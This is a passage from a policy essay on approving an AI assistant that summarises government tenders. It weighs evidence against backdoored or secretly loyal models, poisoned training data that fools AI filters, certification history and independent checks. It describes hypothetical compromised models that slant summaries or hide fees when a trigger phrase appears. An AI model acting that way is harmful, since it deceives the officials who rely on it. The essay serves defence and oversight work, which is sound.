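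An audit by a later model does not help anyone harmed in the meantime. The later model may also descend from the one it is auditing. If Claude's successors examined an early Claude, they would be in the position of the compromised generation in the calculation. The auditor should come from another line of models, or at least from a branch that split off before the suspected fault.

A tampered compiler could also tamper with the disassembler, the tool that Thompson's reviewer would use to inspect executables. An auditor of models is in a better position, because *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* argues that no advanced AI system will be able to hide its weights from a defender in a similar way for the foreseeable future. That seems right about the stored numbers, but it is less reassuring about the software that interprets them, since models already help with safety audits and write most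 of the code at a company like Anthropic. The agency could ask which parts of an auditor's tools a model wrote, and whether the model under examination wrote any of them.

Nobody has publicly reported a retrospective audit of a whole line of models for secret loyalties. Anthropic applied the method on a small scale when it analyzed its old bugs, using a later tool to examine earlier work and finding some of what people had missed.

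#### Retraining from records

The remaining option is to rebuild the model from its records, leaving out whatever is suspect. If the fault was in the second model's summaries, repeating the run exactly would reproduce it, so the contractor would have to replace the summaries and keep everything else the same.

That is possible only if the records show which model produced each text. An attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor text to it, so Forethought proposes tracking and vetting the origin of any data generated midway through training before adding it. Nobody is publicly known to have tested this at scale.

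Even if a developer could afford to retrain a frontier model, it isn't clear what clean material the developer would start from. The Guix programmers could start from 357 bytes that a person can check by hand. The closest equivalent for a language model is text written before models produced much of the internet, and no one can read all of it.

The contractor could replace the summaries and repeat the document assistant's fine-tuning in a few days. But the base model would be unchanged, including whatever its publisher's own models had contributed to it.

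## Combining the evidence into a decision

The agency can't rebuild the document assistant's base model from clean parts, so its authorising official has to decide with gaps in the evidence. A gap in one route matters less if another route covers it. The table rates how well each route detects a fault when competent people carry it out. The ratings are rough judgements, based partly on Banerjee and Aarne's comparison of attackers and defences.

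| Fault and culprit | Origin | Open inspection | Tests of the model | Vetted people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the approved weights | Good | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| An outsider's poisoned web pages give the model an obvious political bias | Poor | Partial | Good | Poor |
| A contractor's employee slants summaries towards a known bidder | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial |
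| A tampered compiler alters the connecting code | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| A foreign state's recruit plants a backdoor with a narrow trigger | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial |
| A company's leaders order a hidden loyalty | Poor | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A government's leaders obtain a hidden loyalty to themselves | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| An earlier AI system passes on a trait through training text | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor |

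No route is good at detecting the narrow backdoor, the two loyalties to people in power or the inherited trait. Combining routes helps most with the backdoor. A recruit who needs a colleague's approval for every change, and leaves a record each time, runs a real risk of exposure even if no test would find the trigger. Combining routes helps less with a loyalty that a company's leaders ordered, because those leaders control both the records and the staff.

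A reader who has been warned about the inherited trait may still find no sign of it in the training text. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect.

Automated filters don't solve the problem for the base model either. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant 250,000, which would still be only 0.00029% of the training data.

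### Why independence matters more than the number of checks

Suppose 2% of systems like the assistant are compromised before anyone examines them. The agency commissions three checks, which miss 50%, 40% and 30% of compromised systems and always pass clean ones. If *m* is the share of compromised systems that get past all three, then

P(compromised, given that it passed) = 0.02*m* / (0.02*m* + 0.98).

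The value of *m* depends on whether the checks miss the same systems.

| How the misses overlap | *m* | Chance that a system that passed is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% | 0.12% |
| One compromised system in ten has a fault that all three miss, and the other misses are independent | 13% | 0.26% |
| Whatever the best check misses, the other two miss as well | 30% | 0.6% |

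If the checks overlap completely, the system is five times as likely to be compromised as it would be if they were independent, even though the agency has three clean reports in both cases. The best check alone would have left the same 0.6% risk, so the other two were a waste of money. Even a blind spot that covers one compromised system in ten more than doubles the remaining risk.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help. If a system has a 2% chance of being compromised, passing ten checks that all miss the same half of compromised systems lowers that chance to about 1%, while passing two independent checks that each miss half lowers it to about 0.5%.

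Checks can share a blind spot for several reasons:

- **The same test supplier.** If the contractor and the agency both buy their tests from one company, a fault that gets past the contractor's test will probably get past the agency's too.
- **The same base model.** An AI auditor built on the assistant's own base model may have picked up the same trait, and may see nothing odd in a slanted summary.
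- **The same agency.** One office may tell every tester to look for political bias, so that nobody compares bidders. The testers may also all depend on that office for their next contract.
- **The same document.** Three assessors who each rely on the contractor's model card will all be wrong about the base model if the card is wrong.

The agency can measure some of this overlap. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples in training data to see whether a developer's filters catch them. The agency could similarly have a researcher prepare 20 versions of the assistant with different hidden biases and give all 20 to each tester. About one version would get past every tester if their misses were independent, and about six if their misses overlapped completely. The exercise would also measure the testers' miss rates, which the agency needs because the figures above are assumptions.

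Nobody knows the true starting risk either. If it were 10% instead of 2%, the results would be about 0.7% with independent checks and 3.2% with complete overlap. An attacker who has studied all three checks can choose a fault that passes them, and miss rates measured on other people's faults would then no longer apply. This is a good reason to keep at least one test secret from the contractor.

### What certification has cost, and how vendors have narrowed it

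Governments already have schemes that grade evidence by level. The closest model for AI is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes a Security Target, a document that states the product's security claims and which parts of the product they cover. An accredited laboratory checks the claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former evaluator.

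The standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, which require increasing amounts of analysis and testing. In the American scheme, commercial laboratories could test up to level 4, and the NSA had to test anything higher, according to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006). The United States has since dropped the levels and evaluates every product in a category against the same requirements. Patel notes that this makes products easier to compare but no longer grades how deeply they are evaluated.

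Evaluation does find faults. Officials told GAO that nearly every product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. It is less clear how much the higher evaluation levels add. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched thousands of certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities. Products with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but not clearly fewer of them (−0.02). These correlations don't show that the higher levels caused the difference, and the database covers some industries poorly. The American scheme could not settle the question because it had no measures of its effectiveness in 2006 and, according to a GAO follow-up, was still not collecting any in August 2010.

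Patel says an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. GAO found that vendors took about six months to prepare the paperwork before testing could begin. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco director said that certification commonly took 10 to 18 months and that products could be obsolete by the time it was finished. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the versions on the approved list were out of date.

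Cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, are certified under a separate scheme, FIPS 140, which has similar problems. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification under the current version can cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, one Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the official list, only 25 of them in the stage marked "Review". At that pace, an AI model could be replaced several times before it was certified.

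Vendors can also make an evaluation easier by narrowing what it covers. GAO found that a vendor could withdraw a security feature from the evaluation after the laboratory had found a flaw in it. Patel describes Security Targets that leave out the parts customers rely on most, or that assign a function such as checking passwords to another system, so the laboratory assumes that function works. Each omission may be reasonable by itself. The Security Target is public, but buyers rarely read it.

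The assumptions about users can be just as narrow. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. *Windows and Common Criteria* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) took this to mean that administrators could make the system secure, not that it was already secure. A study of certified Windows by Shapiro, cited by Janovsky and colleagues, pointed out that the evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users with no hostile members. Few offices connected to the internet could guarantee those conditions.

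Some vendors rely on the same boundaries after certification. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. In several, the vendor argued that the flaw was outside the part of the product that the certificate covered, but gave its reasons only in an unpublished report.

The document assistant's contractor could do much the same by submitting the model for testing without its system prompt or its connection to the tender archive. The agency should therefore decide for itself what the test covers and include everything that can affect a summary.

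### Matching the evidence to the stakes

An AI approval should set the level of scrutiny according to the worst result of a failure, as civil aviation does. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers set the software's level this way, and at higher levels someone other than the author has to carry out more of the checks. A Common Criteria level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined a product, not how much harm the product could do.

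How much an agency should spend on independent checks depends on how much it could lose. Suppose a compromised assistant would cost the agency $50 million in badly awarded contracts. If making the checks independent lowers the chance of compromise from 0.6% to 0.12%, the expected loss falls from about $300,000 to about $60,000. Independence is then worth roughly $240,000, about as much as some full evaluations cost. If the possible loss were only $1 million, independence would be worth about $5,000, and the agency should accept weaker evidence.

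The system's freedom to act matters as well, because an official who reads the original document can stop some of the harm. These four tiers combine the two considerations:

| What the system does | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts text that a person checks against the source | Summaries of published reports | Matching hashes, a list of the models that helped make it, and standard tests |
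| Influences decisions that people make | Summaries of tenders | Also full fine-tuning records, access to the weights, tests that swap bidders' names, and a second tester whom the supplier did not choose |
| Acts alone, where people can undo the result | Paying small invoices | Also a comparison with a version trained on unrelated text, tests with working tools, and constant monitoring |
| Acts alone, where nobody can undo the result | Attacking a military target without human approval | More than current methods can provide |

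Officials will be tempted to put a system in too low a tier, just as vendors are tempted to draw a narrow boundary. An official may say that a person checks every summary, even though that person has 200 to read in a morning. The agency should base the tier on what staff actually do. It can test this by adding a few wrong summaries to the queue without telling staff and counting how many they correct.

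### When approval should lapse

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor issues a security patch, Patel explains, a customer can install it and no longer be running the certified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Agencies would face the same dilemma if an AI system's approval ended with every change. It is better to require a new approval for the changed system and let the agency keep using the old version for a limited time, unless the old version is the problem.

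| Event | Effect on the approval | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a conversion for different chips | It does not carry over to the new version | All tests of the model |
| New tools, data or permissions | It covers only the old ones | The choice of tier, and tests with the new tools |
| A new owner, or a new source for the base model or training text | It ends after a fixed period, such as 90 days | Origin records and vetting, plus tests if the weights have changed |
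| An incident involving this model or a close relative | The agency suspends the affected use at once | The check that should have caught the fault, on every system that relied on it |
| A better audit method | It continues for a fixed period | The new method, on the stored weights |

The first row is stricter than the Common Criteria, which let a vendor ask for an evaluation of only what has changed. Such a partial evaluation is sensible for ordinary software, where a programmer may have altered one module out of hundreds, but fine-tuning can alter every weight slightly, so a tester can't tell in advance which behaviours have stayed the same. The 30 days' notice in the GSA clause is probably too short for a full audit.

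FIPS 140 offers a precedent for the last row. According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, new federal purchases have needed certificates under the current version since September 2026, but existing systems can keep modules that passed the old version within the previous five years. Five years would be far too long for a language model, but some grace period is sensible because agencies would otherwise have an incentive to avoid learning about better tests.

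The agency also needs to notice when something has changed. Patel proposes that certified devices have a command that reports whether they are still in the certified configuration. For the assistant, regular hash checks would do this if they also covered the list of permitted tools. The approval should expire too, perhaps after a year, in case an event goes unreported.

### Buying from several suppliers

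Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy AI systems from several developers and have employees use them to check each other's work. If two suppliers each had an independent 2% chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.04% chance that both were. Even then, the two might favour different parties.

This works only if both systems read the same files. The chance that at least one of the two is compromised is about 4%, nearly double the chance for a single supplier. An agency that instead gave half its tenders to each assistant would therefore be more likely to use a compromised one, although that assistant would see only half the files.

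Having both assistants read everything is expensive because the agency has to approve, pay for and train staff on two systems. It also has to resolve their disagreements, most of which will be innocent. If two honest assistants differed in some important way on 3% of 2,000 files a day, officials would have to review 60 files a day, which would take five hours at five minutes each. The agency could limit the cost by using the second assistant only for large contracts.

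Two suppliers may also share a component without the buyer knowing. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a cryptographic library for Infineon chips that let attackers work out private keys. Janovsky and colleagues traced an early warning about two affected products to two chip certificates, and then to more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those chips. These did not include Estonia's national identity card, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. A government that had bought that chip and one of the first two to spread its risk would have had the same flaw in both.

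For AI systems, the shared component could be a base model, a set of training text or a model that graded the answers. Two assistants fine-tuned from the same open-weight model count as one supplier for some purposes, even if the agency has separate contracts for them. A second supplier also doesn't protect against an official with influence over both. But even when the suppliers aren't independent, an agency with a working alternative can suspend a system after an incident without losing the service.

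### A decision on the document assistant

The assistant belongs in the second tier because officials would use its summaries when choosing between bids. The agency should approve it for sorting files and summarising tenders if the evidence is satisfactory and the contractor accepts some conditions.

The agency can accept the cloud service's existing certificate as evidence about hosting. From the contractor it should demand the fine-tuning text, the prompts and source documents used to produce it, the name and version of the model that wrote it, and any scores another model gave during training. If the contractor bought the text from a broker and can't name the model, the contractor should build the assistant twice, once with text from each of two rival developers' models. If the contractor refuses, the agency has good reason to choose another.

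The tests should use the converted weights on the server, with the real system prompt. Running 50 comparisons for each of the 40 regular bidders would require 4,000 summaries, or about two days of the assistant's normal work. The agency should choose a second tester with different tools and, if that tester uses an AI auditor, check that the auditor has a different base model. A programmer who didn't work with the coding agent should review the connecting code, and someone else should rebuild it and compare the files.

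The agency should attach these conditions:

- The assistant can read files but can't send anything outside the agency, change a document or keep a memory from one tender to the next.
- Each summary links its main claims to passages in the tender, and officials read the price and compliance sections in the original.
- For contracts above a set value, an assistant from another developer summarises the same tender and an official resolves any important difference.
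- The agency keeps its own logs, and its inspector general, who also reports to Congress, gets the test files and results.
- The approval lapses after a year, or earlier under the rules above.

The agency should not let the assistant score or rank bids, reject a bidder, draft the award decision or write to bidders. The assistant should also not write training text for another AI system or help test its own replacement, because a hidden bias could then remain after the approval ends. If the contractor won't provide the fine-tuning text, the agency could still use the assistant in the first tier, for published reports unrelated to procurement.

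None of this evidence would rule out that a trigger phrase in a bidder's tender could make the assistant leave out a missed deadline or a hidden fee. The official who reads the price and compliance sections would still have a fair chance of seeing the fee, and on a large contract the second assistant would probably mention it.
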